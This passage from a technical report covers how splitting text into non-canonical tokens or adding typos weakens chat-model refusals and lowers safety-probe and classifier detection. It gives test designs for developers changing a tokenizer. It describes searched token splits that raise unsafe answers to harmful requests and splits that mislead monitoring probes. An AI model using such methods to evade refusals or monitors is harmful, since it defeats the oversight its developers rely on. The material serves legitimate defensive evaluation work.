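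Results in English do not reliably predict results in other languages. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* covers 27 languages and six tasks. The table gives the average drop in score as a percentage of the score with canonical tokenization.

| Model | Random split | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.8 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 11.4 | 16.1 |
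| Gemma 3 12B | 9.9 | 20.9 |

Models generally lost more in languages whose words the canonical tokenizer already breaks into many pieces. Longer input is not the only cause. On a multilingual version of ARC, splits that added at most 5% to the number of tokens still lowered accuracy by an average of 2.8 points over 24 languages. Accuracy fell from 78.9% to 71.1% in Hungarian, but only from 88.0% to 87.9% in English. These results don't show how much of the full loss comes from length, because splits that add few tokens may also move fewer boundaries.

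A small drop in score can also mean that the test hardly changed the input. Qwen3's tokenizer already splits Gujarati almost into single characters, so a typical sentence has only about 13 valid tokenizations, compared with roughly 10^60 under Gemma 3's tokenizer. Random splits lowered Qwen3's score in Gujarati by less than 2 points and Gemma 3's by about 4. A developer who plans to add Gujarati tokens to Qwen3 can't use retokenization to predict the effect, because the old vocabulary has almost no multi-character Gujarati tokens to split.

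The form of the answer may matter too, but the evidence conflicts. Zheng and colleagues found that models kept more of their performance when writing short answers than when choosing from a list. They suggest that a model benefits from reading its own canonical output as it writes. In the 27-language experiments, however, short-answer tasks generally lost more performance. Refusals are written answers, so a tester should include tasks that require writing.

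### Larger and newer models

Within a model family, larger models usually lose less accuracy when text is split differently. When Yang and colleagues split ARC-Easy text into single characters, Qwen2.5 lost 24.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 6.7 at 3 billion and 2.3 at 7 billion. In the multilingual experiments, random splits lowered Qwen3's score on a reading task by 14.6% at 4 billion parameters, 12.0% at 8 billion and 10.8% at 14 billion.

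Size is a much weaker predictor when comparing models from different families. Mistral 7B lost 58.4 points on the ARC-Easy test, far more than the similarly sized Qwen2.5. On HumanEval, Jain and colleagues found a larger gap between scores on canonical and retokenized prompts for Gemma 3 27B than for Qwen3 8B. Current flagship models may handle retokenized text well, but developers should test each model rather than rely on its size.

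### Differences that remain inside the model

Even a model that answers correctly doesn't process every split identically. Jain and colleagues compared the residual stream at the last prompt token for canonical and retokenized versions of the same programming problems. During OLMo 2's pretraining, the average difference shrank in most of the layers they examined but never disappeared, and it grew in the final layer. Only a normalization step separates that layer from the one before, so part of the growth may be a change of scale.

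Refusal probes often read the last prompt token, so a retokenized request can give a probe an unfamiliar input even when the model answers correctly. The same difference could affect whether the model refuses or complies.

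## Testing whether refusals hold when text is split differently

A model that refuses a harmful request in its canonical tokenization may answer the same text split into different tokens, as Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck first reported in *Adversarial Tokenization* (2025). *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) had found a hint of this while testing retokenization as a defense against other attacks. With no attack present, randomly skipping 40% of the tokenizer's merges increased the chat model Vicuna's rate of answering harmful requests from 6% to 11%. The rate barely changed for Guanaco (31% to 33%) and fell slightly for Falcon (78% to 73%).

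### Refusal rates in three models

The best measurements come from Wolf and colleagues, who gave three chat models 200 harmful requests from AdvBench. The table shows the percentage of answers that Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, labeled unsafe. The random splits added 21 to 40 tokens to each request. For the last column, the researchers searched for splits that weaken refusals.

| Model | Canonical | Random deep splits | Searched splits |
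|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.0 | 22.8 | 40.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.0 | Not reported | 32.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.0 | Not reported | 38.5 |

The ranking of the models is unreliable, because the margin of error for OLMo's 40.0% is nearly seven percentage points either way. All three models refuse almost every request in canonical form, so an ordinary safety evaluation would miss the weakness.

The random and searched figures for OLMo count different things. The 22.8% is a share of attempts, while the 40.0% is a share of requests, each with one searched split. If every request were equally likely to fail, five random splits of each would produce at least one unsafe answer for

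1 − (1 − 0.228)^5 ≈ 73%

of them. If the same few requests fail every time, the share would be much lower. A tester should therefore report both the average over attempts and the share of requests that fail at least once.

None of these models had a new vocabulary. The results show that moving token boundaries is enough to weaken refusals, but not how much a tokenizer transplant would weaken them. The random splits were extreme. When Wolf and colleagues split their training prompts this way, the number of tokens rose to 3.6 times the canonical number on average. A new tokenizer rarely splits ordinary text so finely, at least in a language it was built for. The smaller changes in Vicuna and Guanaco may be a better guide to milder splits, though both models date from a time when safety training was less thorough.

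Further training can make the problem worse. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless instructions in canonical form raised OLMo's unsafe rate under searched splits from 40% to 50%. This matters for vocabulary extension because developers often fine-tune on instructions after adding tokens.

### The effect of a single split

When Wolf and colleagues split harmless sentences one token at a time, most splits had little effect on the model's loss on a fixed continuation, but a few had a large effect. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the continuation's probability, measured in nats, and Δ is the change in loss after a split.

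The median change in loss was 0.11 nats. The largest, 4.02 nats, came from splitting "river" into "riv" and "er" in a sentence about a canyon. The worst tenth of the splits that raised the loss caused a third of the total increase.

Harmful splits were hard to predict. Which sentence was split explained 18% of the variation in Δ, and adding seven properties of the split, such as how common the token is and where the cut falls, raised this only to 21%. A tester therefore can't replace a broad sample with a few splits that look harmful. Splits in Python code, with a median of 0.29 nats, did more harm than splits in prose.

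These figures describe a pretrained model reading harmless text, so they measure comprehension, not refusal. Instruction tuning also changes which positions are sensitive. By the researchers' measure, the tuned versions of OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 kept 30% to 44% of the pretrained model's sensitivity pattern, and Olmo 3 kept about 10%. Finding a chat model's sensitive positions therefore requires testing the finished model.

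Wolf and colleagues then checked whether anything about a request predicts that its refusal will fail under splits found by search. The strength of the model's preference for refusing the canonical version did not predict failure, with an AUC of 0.485, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Sensitivity to single splits predicted it slightly better, with an AUC of 0.62 to 0.64. They computed these values before correcting an error in their chat template, so the exact numbers may change. Still, a firm refusal of the canonical version does not seem to be evidence that the refusal will survive a different split.

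### Mismatched generalization

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) introduced the term "mismatched generalization" for cases where a model can process an input that its safety training didn't cover, so it responds as it would to any other request.

Retokenization fits this description unusually well because it leaves the text of a request unchanged. Other jailbreaks change the wording, so one could argue that the model was answering a different question. Geh and colleagues attribute the gap to scale, since safety training uses far less data than pretraining.

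Wei and colleagues argue that making models larger won't by itself solve the problem. A more capable model understands more kinds of unusual input, so more of what it understands falls outside its safety training unless that training expands too. They call for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Larger models do tend to read retokenized text better, which supports the claim about understanding. But they may also generalize their refusals better, and the three models above, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, are too small and too few to show which effect is stronger.

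A rival explanation is that retokenization simply confuses the model, and that the unsafe answers are one more symptom of general damage. Confusion is certainly part of the picture, since random splits cost OLMo 2 a large share of its benchmark scores. But a model that has lost the meaning of a request can't give a useful harmful answer to it. Confusion can even hide the weakness. Suppose OLMo had understood only 60% of the randomly split requests. Its unsafe answers would then make up

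22.8 / 60 = 38%

of the requests it understood. Wolf and colleagues also found that a probe for refusal lost more accuracy under searched splits than under random ones of the same depth, while a probe for the topic of the request did not.

### Who can send a retokenized request

A person typing into a chat window can't choose the tokens, because the service's tokenizer chooses them. Sending a non-canonical sequence requires control over token IDs, the numbers that stand for tokens in the vocabulary. Anyone who runs an open-weight model has this control, and so does a customer whose interface accepts token IDs. Wolf and colleagues point out that such a customer doesn't need to see the model's probabilities, because random splits already work on a substantial share of attempts.

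A service that accepts only text and tokenizes it itself prevents users from choosing how their text is split. A service that has to accept token IDs can get nearly the same protection by decoding them to text and encoding the text again. This can lose information, because different tokens sometimes decode to the same string. Geh and colleagues counted 8,381 pairs of such tokens in Gemma 2. The service should also add the chat-turn markers itself after encoding the user's text. Otherwise, a user could type a marker's name and have the tokenizer turn it into a real marker.

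Token-level interfaces are useful because a model can write a non-canonical sequence, and decoding it to text and encoding it again may change the tokens. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* describes how, when developers train agents by reinforcement learning, the training program may then score tokens that the model never wrote. vLLM, a widely used program for running models, can therefore return the exact token IDs. LMSYS (2026), a group that develops open-source tools for running models, recommends a "token-in-token-out" design, in which the training program evaluates exactly the tokens that the model read and wrote.

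It is safer for an interface to return token IDs than to accept them, so a developer should check which it does. According to Microsoft's documentation for its agent-training framework, OpenAI's public interface doesn't return token IDs, and different serving programs can turn identical requests into quite different tokens. Odd splits can therefore occur without an attacker. A developer who moves a model to new serving software should compare the old and new token sequences for a set of ordinary conversations before testing anything else.

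### Typing errors

Blocking token IDs does not protect against typing errors. Wolf and colleagues replaced eight random characters in each of the 200 harmful requests and let the tokenizer encode the result normally. OLMo's unsafe rate rose from 0.0% to 19.5%, close to the rate for random deep splits. These changes required no search, and any user could type them.

Misspellings change the text as well as the tokens, so this experiment can't separate the two effects, which may be similar. Jain and colleagues found that typos shift OLMo 2's residual stream much as retokenization does, and that this shift also shrank during pretraining in every layer they examined except the final one.

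Misspelled requests have a practical advantage over retokenized ones for testing a vocabulary change, because both models can be given the same text and each tokenizer can split it in its usual way. A particular retokenization may need tokens that the new vocabulary no longer contains.

### A test for a changed model

The tester should run the original and the changed model on the same requests, in four versions:

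| Version of the request | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Canonical, under each model's own tokenizer | Refusals in normal use |
| Random splits at several depths | How much refusals depend on token boundaries |
| Split at the new tokenizer's boundaries, original model only | The part of the change that comes from boundaries alone |
| Random character substitutions | Typing errors, which any user can make |

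Splitting depth is easiest to compare as a ratio to the canonical number of tokens, because adding 20 tokens splits a ten-word request into small pieces but hardly changes a long document. Reasonable ratios to test would be 1.1, 1.3, 2 and 3.5. The lower ratios resemble the effect of changing tokenizers on ordinary text, and the highest is close to the splits that weakened OLMo's refusals. The unsafe rate may not rise steadily with depth, because very fine splits also make requests harder to understand.

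Only the way the user's text is split should change, while the chat template keeps its canonical tokens. Small template mistakes can badly distort the results. In an earlier version of their evaluation, Wolf and colleagues generated OLMo's responses without an assistant turn and left a newline out of the template during the search. They reported an unsafe rate of 56.5% for searched splits, which fell to 40.0% after they corrected both errors. A tokenizer transplant often changes the template too, so the tester should print the full token sequence for a few prompts and check it by hand.

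Random splits underestimate what a determined attacker could find. For a service that accepts only text, the canonical and misspelled versions matter most, and the random splits are mainly useful for diagnosing failures. A developer who plans to release a model's weights should also arrange an adversarial test, because users will have full control over the tokens.

The tester can check for over-refusal with XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones. The three models in the table above refused 6% to 7% of the XSTest prompts they received in canonical form. The tester should split and misspell these prompts in the same way as the harmful ones, because a user who makes typing mistakes should still get an answer.

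This control needs its own judge. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that a harm classifier such as Llama Guard correctly labels a refusal as safe text, so it can't detect that the refusal was unnecessary. Searching for refusal phrases is better but unreliable. Wolf and colleagues' search missed between 7% and 30.5% of refusals of misspelled requests, depending on the model version. It missed the largest share in the versions that seemed to refuse least, which exaggerated the differences between versions.

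**Capability.** Ordinary questions under the same splits and misspellings show whether a fall in the unsafe rate comes from confusion.

The tester should also sort responses to harmful requests into refusals, compliance and nonsense, as after a transplant. Wei and colleagues use a broader third group, "unclear", which includes coherent answers to the wrong question, such as how to make a bath bomb when the user asked about a bomb.

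### Judging the answers

The choice of automatic judge can change a test's conclusion. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight judges to the same 1,040 responses from Llama 2 and Llama 3, produced under one kind of attack. Between 1.9% and 7.7% of responses counted as harmful, depending on the judge and the model. One judge rated Llama 2 more vulnerable and another rated Llama 3 more vulnerable, while a human annotator found little difference (4.2% and 5.0%).

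Some of these disagreements were errors, as when OpenAI's moderation tool flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. Others came from different definitions of harm. One judge may score whether the model did what the user wanted, and another whether the text could hurt anyone. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) found weak agreement among seven judges, with a kappa of about 0.23, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The judges that score compliance differed systematically from those that match answers to a list of hazards. A majority vote doesn't remove this problem, because the outcome depends on how many judges of each kind are on the panel.

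The choice of judge also affects results for retokenization. Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of OLMo further on canonical prompts only. Llama Guard rated 32.5% of its answers under searched splits unsafe, while the HarmBench classifier rated 13.0% unsafe. Llama Guard also flagged 73% of meaningless responses, which were extremely short or repetitive and contained nothing harmful. One retrained version of Llama 3.2 3B seemed to answer 19% of canonical harmful requests unsafely, but the figure fell to 0.5% once the researchers stopped counting such responses as unsafe.

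*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on responses to several attacks and found them only slightly more accurate than chance. A tester should normally expect higher accuracy, because another judge had already flagged every response in the comparison, which excluded the easy refusals. The paper's suggested correction is still useful. The tester labels a sample of flagged responses by hand and multiplies the reported unsafe rate by the share that are really harmful.

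Wolf and colleagues labeled 56 responses that Llama Guard had flagged and found 39 of them harmful, or 70%. Of the rest, nine were off the topic of the request, seven were refusals and one was meaningless. Applied to OLMo's result for searched splits, the correction gives

0.40 · 0.70 = 0.28.

This estimate is rough because the labeled responses date from before the template was corrected. But even 28% is far above the canonical rate.

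Two judges with different criteria and some human labels are a practical minimum. Human annotators can focus on the responses where the judges disagree. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, all eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, and the other 112 included 39 of the 48 that the human annotator considered harmful. Also labeling a smaller random sample of the agreed cases would catch errors that the judges share. The tester should report the definition of harm, each judge's version and prompt, and the score at which an answer counts as unsafe.

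### How many requests to test

An unsafe rate of zero is always a statement about the size of the test. If the true rate is p and the requests are independent, the chance of seeing no unsafe answer in n requests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the test leaves reasonably open:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

For n = 200, the one-sided upper limit p is about 1.5%. OLMo's rate of 0.0% on canonical requests is therefore compatible with a true rate of one unsafe answer in 67 requests. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports several rates of 0.0% with intervals that reach 1.9%, which is about what a two-sided 95% interval gives for 200 requests. A tester needs about 3,000 requests with no unsafe answers to bring the one-sided limit down to 0.1%.

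Testing more splits of the same requests helps less than it seems to, because their outcomes are related. If ρ is the correlation between the outcomes for two splits of one request, then m splits of each of n requests are worth about

n · m / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

independent trials. With 200 requests, ten splits each and ρ = 0.5, the 2,000 responses are worth about 364. For the same reason, the margin of error should come from resampling whole requests and not individual responses.

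Comparing the original and changed models request by request makes the test more sensitive. Suppose that 12 requests change from refusal to an unsafe answer after the vocabulary change and two change in the opposite direction. If the vocabulary change had no effect, each of these 14 requests would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time. Requests on which both models behave the same way don't enter the calculation, so a few consistent failures can reveal a problem that would be missed by comparing the models' overall refusal rates.

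## Testing whether monitors still detect harmful requests

When a model stops refusing some harmful requests, a probe may still detect them, allowing the developer to block the answers. This backup works only if the probe and the refusals fail on different requests. The evidence so far, all from models with their original vocabularies, suggests that they often fail on the same ones.

### A refusal probe under retokenization

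Wolf and colleagues fitted a linear probe to separate harmful from harmless requests in OLMo 2 7B. The probe reads the residual stream at layer 32, at the last token of the chat template, just before the model begins its answer. They fitted it on canonically tokenized prompts and then froze it. They also fitted a topic probe, which sorts harmful requests into six groups, including malware, fraud and weapons. The table gives each probe's accuracy on 63 harmful prompts not used to fit either probe.

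| Tokenization | Refusal probe | Topic probe |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 1.000 | 0.762 |
| Random splits, same depth as the searched ones | 0.603 | 0.571 |
| Splits found by searching for unsafe answers | 0.317 | 0.587 |

The refusal probe's total loss of 0.683 has two parts:

(1.000 − 0.603) + (0.603 − 0.317) = 0.397 + 0.286.

Random splits that add the same number of tokens reduce the probe's detection by 0.397, so that much of the drop is due to depth. The other 0.286 comes from the search, which selected splits only for making the model comply. Those splits also made the requests harder for the probe to detect.

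The topic probe lost accuracy to depth and nothing more to the search. The difference between 0.571 and 0.587 is a single prompt. Depth alone did serious damage to the topic probe, however. Always guessing the most common topic gives 0.35, so random splits removed

(0.762 − 0.571) / (0.762 − 0.35) ≈ 46%

of its margin above guessing.

A topic probe is not inherently safer than a refusal probe. When Wolf and colleagues searched for token splits that mislead the topic probe, it misclassified 36 of the 49 prompts it had previously classified correctly, while the refusal probe still flagged about 90% of all the prompts. Someone who can choose the tokens and run the probe could probably target any single monitor this way.

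With 63 prompts, each of the two lower refusal-probe scores has a standard error of about six percentage points, and the perfect canonical score is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 4.6%. The accuracies all come from one model, and they cover only harmful prompts, so they don't measure false alarms on retokenized harmless ones.

Milder splits seem to do much less harm. In older measurements, which the researchers haven't repeated since correcting their chat template, splitting one or two tokens left the probe's accuracy at 0.987. That figure probably includes harmless prompts, because another accuracy in the same set, 0.992, is impossible with 63 prompts. If half the prompts were harmless and the probe got all of those right, its accuracy on the harmful half was

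2 · 0.987 − 1 = 0.974.

With the same correction, the older result for random deep splits falls from 0.812 to 0.624, close to the 0.603 in the table. A new tokenizer that moves only a few boundaries in each request might therefore weaken a probe only slightly, although a transplant also changes vectors.

### Do the probe and the refusals fail together?

In the older measurements, the probe detected 40% of the prompts under searched splits, but only 17% of those that the model answered, where a backup would have been most useful. The probe's margin on the canonical version of a prompt predicted which refusals would fail only slightly better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.51 to 0.53.

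The probe's position may explain part of this. According to earlier work that Wolf and colleagues cite, the last template token carries more information about whether the model will refuse than about whether the request is harmful. A probe there may partly detect the coming refusal, and if so, it would fail on harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse. A probe applied to the user's own words might fail on different requests, which would be worth testing on retokenized prompts before relying on either probe.

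It is also unclear whether the signal disappears or only moves to a direction that the probe doesn't measure. Wolf and colleagues conclude that it disappears, because a newly fitted probe did no better than the frozen one on the unmodified model. But they fitted both probes to the same kind of data, that model's canonical activations, so the two should agree whether the signal disappeared or moved. A better test would be to fit a probe on some retokenized prompts and evaluate it on others. If that probe detected harmful requests, a developer could repair the monitor without changing the model.

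### Ordinary typing errors

Most services encode the user's text themselves, so their probes will meet typing errors far more often than deliberate retokenization. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, measured what such errors do inside Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B. They replaced a letter with its neighbor on the keyboard and compared the activations before and after. At the edited token, the residual stream rotated by 43 to 56 degrees on average, while its length hardly changed. Two vectors of length R at an angle θ are

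2R · sin(θ/2)

apart, so the activation moved by 73% to 94% of its own length.

For this measurement, the researchers used only typos that didn't change the word's token count, so a longer sequence can't explain the rotation.

In these measurements from Llama, the effect falls below 15% of its original size after about ten tokens. The danger for a probe that reads the last token of the user's message therefore depends heavily on how close the error is to the end of the message.

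| Edit | Tokens between the edit and the reading position | Rotation there |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong neighboring key | 10 | 4.7° |
| Missing space | 10 | 3.4° |
| Question mark changed to a period | 1 | 7.9° |
| Question mark changed to a slash | 1 | 26.4° |

For comparison, the activations for two unrelated prompts differ by 34.6 degrees at that position, so ending a question with a slash moves the activation about three quarters as far as replacing the whole prompt does.

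David and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect malicious messages, using 29 datasets. The malicious messages included jailbreaks, harmful requests, scams and prompt injections, which are hidden instructions meant to take control of a model. The probe reads the last token of the user's message in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers then altered each test message with up to five small edits, mostly near the end, changing 3.3 characters on average.

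With the threshold set so that 1% of harmless messages raised an alarm, detection fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. Out of 1,000 malicious messages, the probe missed

1,000 · (1 − 0.974) = 26

before the edits and

1,000 · (1 − 0.854) = 146

after them. The researchers had reset the threshold for the edited messages to keep false alarms at 1%, so a new threshold can't close this gap. The AUC barely changed, from 0.998 to 0.993. A tester who reported only that number would overlook more than a fivefold increase in misses.

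The median malicious message's score barely changed, but scores in the worst-affected 5% fell by at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1.

These results don't show how much of the loss comes from changed token boundaries and how much from changed characters, because David and colleagues controlled for the number of tokens only when they measured the rotation. A tester could separate the two causes by comparing three versions of each message: the original, the misspelled one, and the correctly spelled one split into tokens at the same places as the misspelling. If the tokenizer splits "hotwirw" into "hot", "wir" and "w", the third version would split "hotwire" into "hot", "wir" and "e". This changes only the token boundaries, but it requires a vocabulary that contains the necessary pieces.

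### Where a probe should read

A probe can also combine activations from many tokens. The whole-message designs that David and colleagues tested first pass each token's activation through a small network, which gives a vector y_j for token j. A learned vector v then turns it into a score, s_j = v · y_j. The designs differ in how they combine the scores of n tokens:

- A plain average gives every token the same weight: (s₁ + … + s_n) / n.
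- An attention probe computes Σ a_j · s_j, where the weights a_j add up to one and are proportional to exp(q · y_j). The learned vector q determines which tokens count most.
- A maximum probe keeps only the highest s_j.

The attention and maximum probes do this ten times with different learned vectors and add the results. The table shows how many percentage points each design's detection rate fell at a 1% false-alarm rate. For the last column, the researchers put a typo in every second word.

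| What the probe reads | Edits mostly near the end | Typos in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Last 16 tokens, plain average | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Whole message, plain average | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Whole message, attention | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Whole message, maximum | 0.5 | 3.9 |

Edits near the end of a message distort the one activation that a last-token probe uses, while a whole-message probe also uses the earlier tokens. Typos throughout the message distort many activations. A plain average includes all of them, but an attention or maximum probe can rely on the tokens that still carry a clear signal.

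A more powerful classifier at the same position didn't help. A small network reading only the last token lost 12.5 points, about as many as the linear probe.

A new tokenizer moves token boundaries throughout a message, so its effect may resemble the last column more than the middle one. If so, the most worrying design is a plain average over the whole message. However, no one appears to have compared these designs on a transplanted model, and a new tokenizer would usually leave far more words intact than this test did.

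The number of tokens also affects a monitor that averages token scores, even if every activation stays equally informative. Suppose one token in a 20-token message scores 10 and the others score 0, so the average is 0.5. If a new tokenizer splits the harmless words more finely and the message becomes 30 tokens long, the average falls to 0.33. A monitor with a threshold of 0.4 would then no longer flag the message.

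A maximum probe has the opposite problem, because every extra token is another chance of a false alarm. If each token in a harmless message has a small, independent chance ε of crossing the threshold, the chance of an alarm is

1 − (1 − ε)^n.

For ε = 0.0001, this is 1.0% with 100 tokens and 3.5% with 360. Neighboring tokens are not independent, so the actual increase would be smaller. Vocabulary extension reverses both effects because it shortens text in the new language.

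### Two repairs for last-token probes

One fix is to train the probe on misspelled text. David and colleagues gave each training message a random combination of typos, capitalization errors and changed punctuation. Detection on the edited test messages rose from 85.4% to 93.8%, and detection on unedited messages didn't get worse. But the developer has to guess which errors users will make, and the probe may be worse at detecting harmful requests that contain other errors.

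The more effective repair takes advantage of how quickly the disturbance fades. It works as follows:

1. The service processes the user's message and keeps the model's cache, the stored intermediate results for each token.
2. It appends a fixed, neutral text of about 30 tokens and runs the model on it.
3. The probe reads the last token of this suffix.
4. The service discards the suffix and generates the answer from the original cache.

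The suffix doesn't affect the answer because the model's state returns to what it was before. After the researchers refitted the probe at the new position, it detected 99.3% of unedited malicious messages and 98.7% of edited ones. The extra computation took less than 4 milliseconds for a single request and 71 to 135 milliseconds for a batch of 32. Putting the suffix in a separate system turn left about half as much disturbance as putting it inside the user's message.

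A developer who uses this method has to check the suffix after a vocabulary change. The new tokenizer may split the suffix differently, and the suffix's system turn depends on chat markers that a transplant can damage. Either change would move the probe's reading position from the one it was trained on.

The suffix results also cover only edits near the end. If every second word had a typo, some typos would still be close to the suffix, but many more would come earlier in the message, so the suffix could help less.

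Both versions of the probe did far worse on unfamiliar data. The researchers trained probes on all the datasets but one and tested them on the one left out. Across the seven datasets with both malicious and harmless messages, the ordinary last-token probe detected an average of 38.9% of malicious messages at a 1% false-alarm rate. The suffix raised this to 47.2% but didn't make detection more resistant to typos, which lowered the rate by 4.5 points with the suffix and 3.5 points without it.

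False alarms can be just as bad. On a dataset of harmless conversations about using tools, all five designs with a fixed threshold of 0.5 wrongly flagged more than 97% of messages. A developer who extends a vocabulary for a new language often also gets new users and new kinds of requests, and this change in traffic could reduce the monitor's accuracy more than the new tokens do.

### Probe designs for a deployed model

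Kramár and colleagues faced a similar problem when they built probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on short prompts because training on long ones cost 22 times as much, but the probes also had to work on prompts of up to a million tokens. The table gives error rates in percent. For the last column, the researchers applied known jailbreaks to short prompts.

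| Probe | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on long prompts | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, plain average | 99.1 | 0.5 | 70.5 |
| Attention | 87.9 | 0.0 | 2.4 |
| Maximum | 0.4 | 7.8 | 5.2 |
| Attention in ten-token windows, highest window | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

The pattern matches the arithmetic above. Long prompts dilute an average over tokens and give a maximum over tokens more chances to raise a false alarm. A tokenizer change alters prompt length by far less, so the errors it causes should be smaller but in the same directions.

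The windowed probe is a compromise. Its score for each window is an attention-weighted average,

Σ a_j · s_j / Σ a_j, summed over the ten tokens.

A short harmful passage can largely determine its own window's score, however long the rest of the prompt is, and a single odd token has less influence than on a maximum probe. Kramár and colleagues chose this windowed design for their further experiments. It still missed 42% of attacks that another Gemini model had rewritten as part of a story, so it can't be relied on to stop a determined attacker.

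To set the threshold, they minimized a weighted average of the error rates on separate validation data. False alarms on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. These weights are a policy choice about which mistakes matter most. A developer who resets the threshold after a vocabulary change should keep the same weights, because otherwise it will be hard to tell whether the monitor changed or only the policy did.

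They also combined the probe with a language model. The system accepts requests whose probe score is below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper threshold, and sends the rest to the language model to judge. The combination sent about 8% of requests to the language model and had a lower error rate than either the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide.

This arrangement gives a developer an early warning after a vocabulary change. If the share of requests referred to the language model jumps, the probe's scores have probably drifted. But if a harmful request's score drops below the lower threshold, the language model never receives the request and can't catch it. This could easily happen, because some of the misspelled messages in the experiment by David and colleagues had large enough drops in score.

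### Noise from hardware and batching

A probe's score can change a little even when the text, tokens and weights stay the same. A graphics processor may add numbers in a different order when it handles more requests at once, which changes the rounding. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) tested whether this matters, using three models, three batch sizes and three numerical formats.

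For a probe that reads the prompt, changing the batch size or number format flipped only 0.076% of verdicts, or about one in 1,300. With float32, the most precise format, changing the batch size alone flipped none.

The size of the disturbance explains the difference from retokenization. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, a new batch size moved an activation by about 1% of its length. In the OLMo experiment by Wolf and colleagues, random deep splits moved the last prompt token's activation on harmful requests by a squared distance of 0.454 relative to its squared length, or

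√0.454 ≈ 67%

of its length. If several percent of a probe's verdicts on prompts change after a transplant, rounding is therefore a very unlikely cause.

Khatri's probes, though, classified movie reviews and spam, which is easier than most safety tasks. A safety probe with many scores near its threshold could be more sensitive to noise. A developer can measure this noise by running the unmodified model twice with different batch sizes and counting how many of the probe's verdicts differ.

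Probes that read the model's answer are less stable, because rounding can change which token the model writes next, and the two runs then produce different text. By the twentieth generated token, verdicts differed in 12.9% of cases where the text had diverged, but in 0.15% of cases where the tokens still matched. To compare an original and a changed model fairly, a tester should therefore give both the same written answers instead of letting each write its own.

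Khatri suggests encoding a finished answer again before running the probe on it. This makes the probe's result easier to reproduce, but encoding the text again can change the tokens, so the developer should also keep the original token IDs.

Much of this instability doesn't show up in overall accuracy. At the twentieth token, 2.76% of verdicts changed, but accuracy moved by only 0.31 percentage points because new errors mostly canceled out corrected ones. The same can happen after a vocabulary change, so the tester should compare probe verdicts request by request, as with refusals.

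Monitoring failed completely in one case, because Gemma-3-4B's activations exceeded the largest number that the float16 format can hold and the model produced invalid values. In most programming languages, checking whether an invalid value is above a threshold returns "false", so a monitor that doesn't check for invalid values would treat every such request as harmless. The monitoring code should stop with an error instead.

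### Classifiers with their own tokenizer

Some services also use a separate text classifier. It doesn't read the chat model's activations, so a vocabulary change in the chat model can't damage it directly. If someone sends the chat model a retokenized request, the service can decode the tokens to text, and the classifier's own tokenizer will encode that text as a canonical sequence.

This protection works only if the service sends text, rather than the user's token IDs, to the classifier. Geh and colleagues found that separate safety classifiers also missed more harmful requests when the text was split into tokens differently.

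The disadvantage is that a classifier judges the text without information about how the chat model read it, so it cannot detect when a glitch token makes the chat model misread a harmless request. Decoding can also lose part of the input. Many tokenizer libraries can omit special tokens when they turn a sequence back into text, so a new word that a developer wrongly registered as a special token can disappear before the classifier receives the request. Developers can easily check for this by decoding every added token with the service's own settings and confirming that its text appears.

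Typing errors remain in the text, so they reach the classifier as well. Evans, Schulz and Yeung (2025), in *The TokenBreak Attack*, found that small edits got past classifiers whose tokenizers use BPE or the similar WordPiece method, but not past those that use Unigram, which picks the most probable way to split each word. A developer choosing a classifier to back up a probe should test both on the same misspelled requests and count how many get past both. Their separate miss rates aren't enough, because if each misses 10%, the share that both miss could be anywhere from zero to 10%.

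### What to log

A developer can diagnose a failing monitor much faster with records from before the change. The most useful ones are cheap to keep.

| Record | What it helps to find |
|---|---|
| The token IDs the model received, and whether encoding the text again gives the same sequence | Retokenized input, or serving software that encodes text differently |
| Characters per token, separately for each language | Disguised text and unusual splits |
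| The probe's raw score and the position it read | Drift that hasn't yet changed any verdicts, and template errors |
| Versions of the weights, tokenizer, chat template, probe and threshold | The change that came just before a problem |
| Batch size, numerical format and hardware | Differences due to rounding |
| The text classifier's verdict and whether the model refused | Requests on which the safeguards disagree |

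*Broken-Token (2025)* proposes using the average number of characters per token to detect disguised prompts. Text in a cipher or other unusual encoding breaks into many short tokens. If English normally averages four characters per token, a message that averages 1.2 may be disguised. A few typos in a long message won't change the average much, so this measure can't replace testing a monitor on misspelled text.

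The normal value also depends on the language and the tokenizer. Qwen3 splits ordinary Gujarati into almost single characters, so a fixed limit would flag all of it. After a vocabulary change, the developer has to measure the normal values again.

If a service accepts token IDs, comparing the sequence it receives with the canonical one is a better check than counting characters, because the comparison also detects splits that add no tokens. A mismatch can occur without an attack, since the conversation may contain the model's own non-canonical output.

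### When to reset the threshold and when to refit

If a vocabulary change raises or lowers all of a probe's scores by about the same amount, harmful requests still score higher than harmless ones, and resetting the threshold restores the old performance. If the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap more than before, no threshold will separate them as well, and the probe's weights need to be refitted.

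A tester can find out which has happened by running the same labeled requests through the changed model in three ways:

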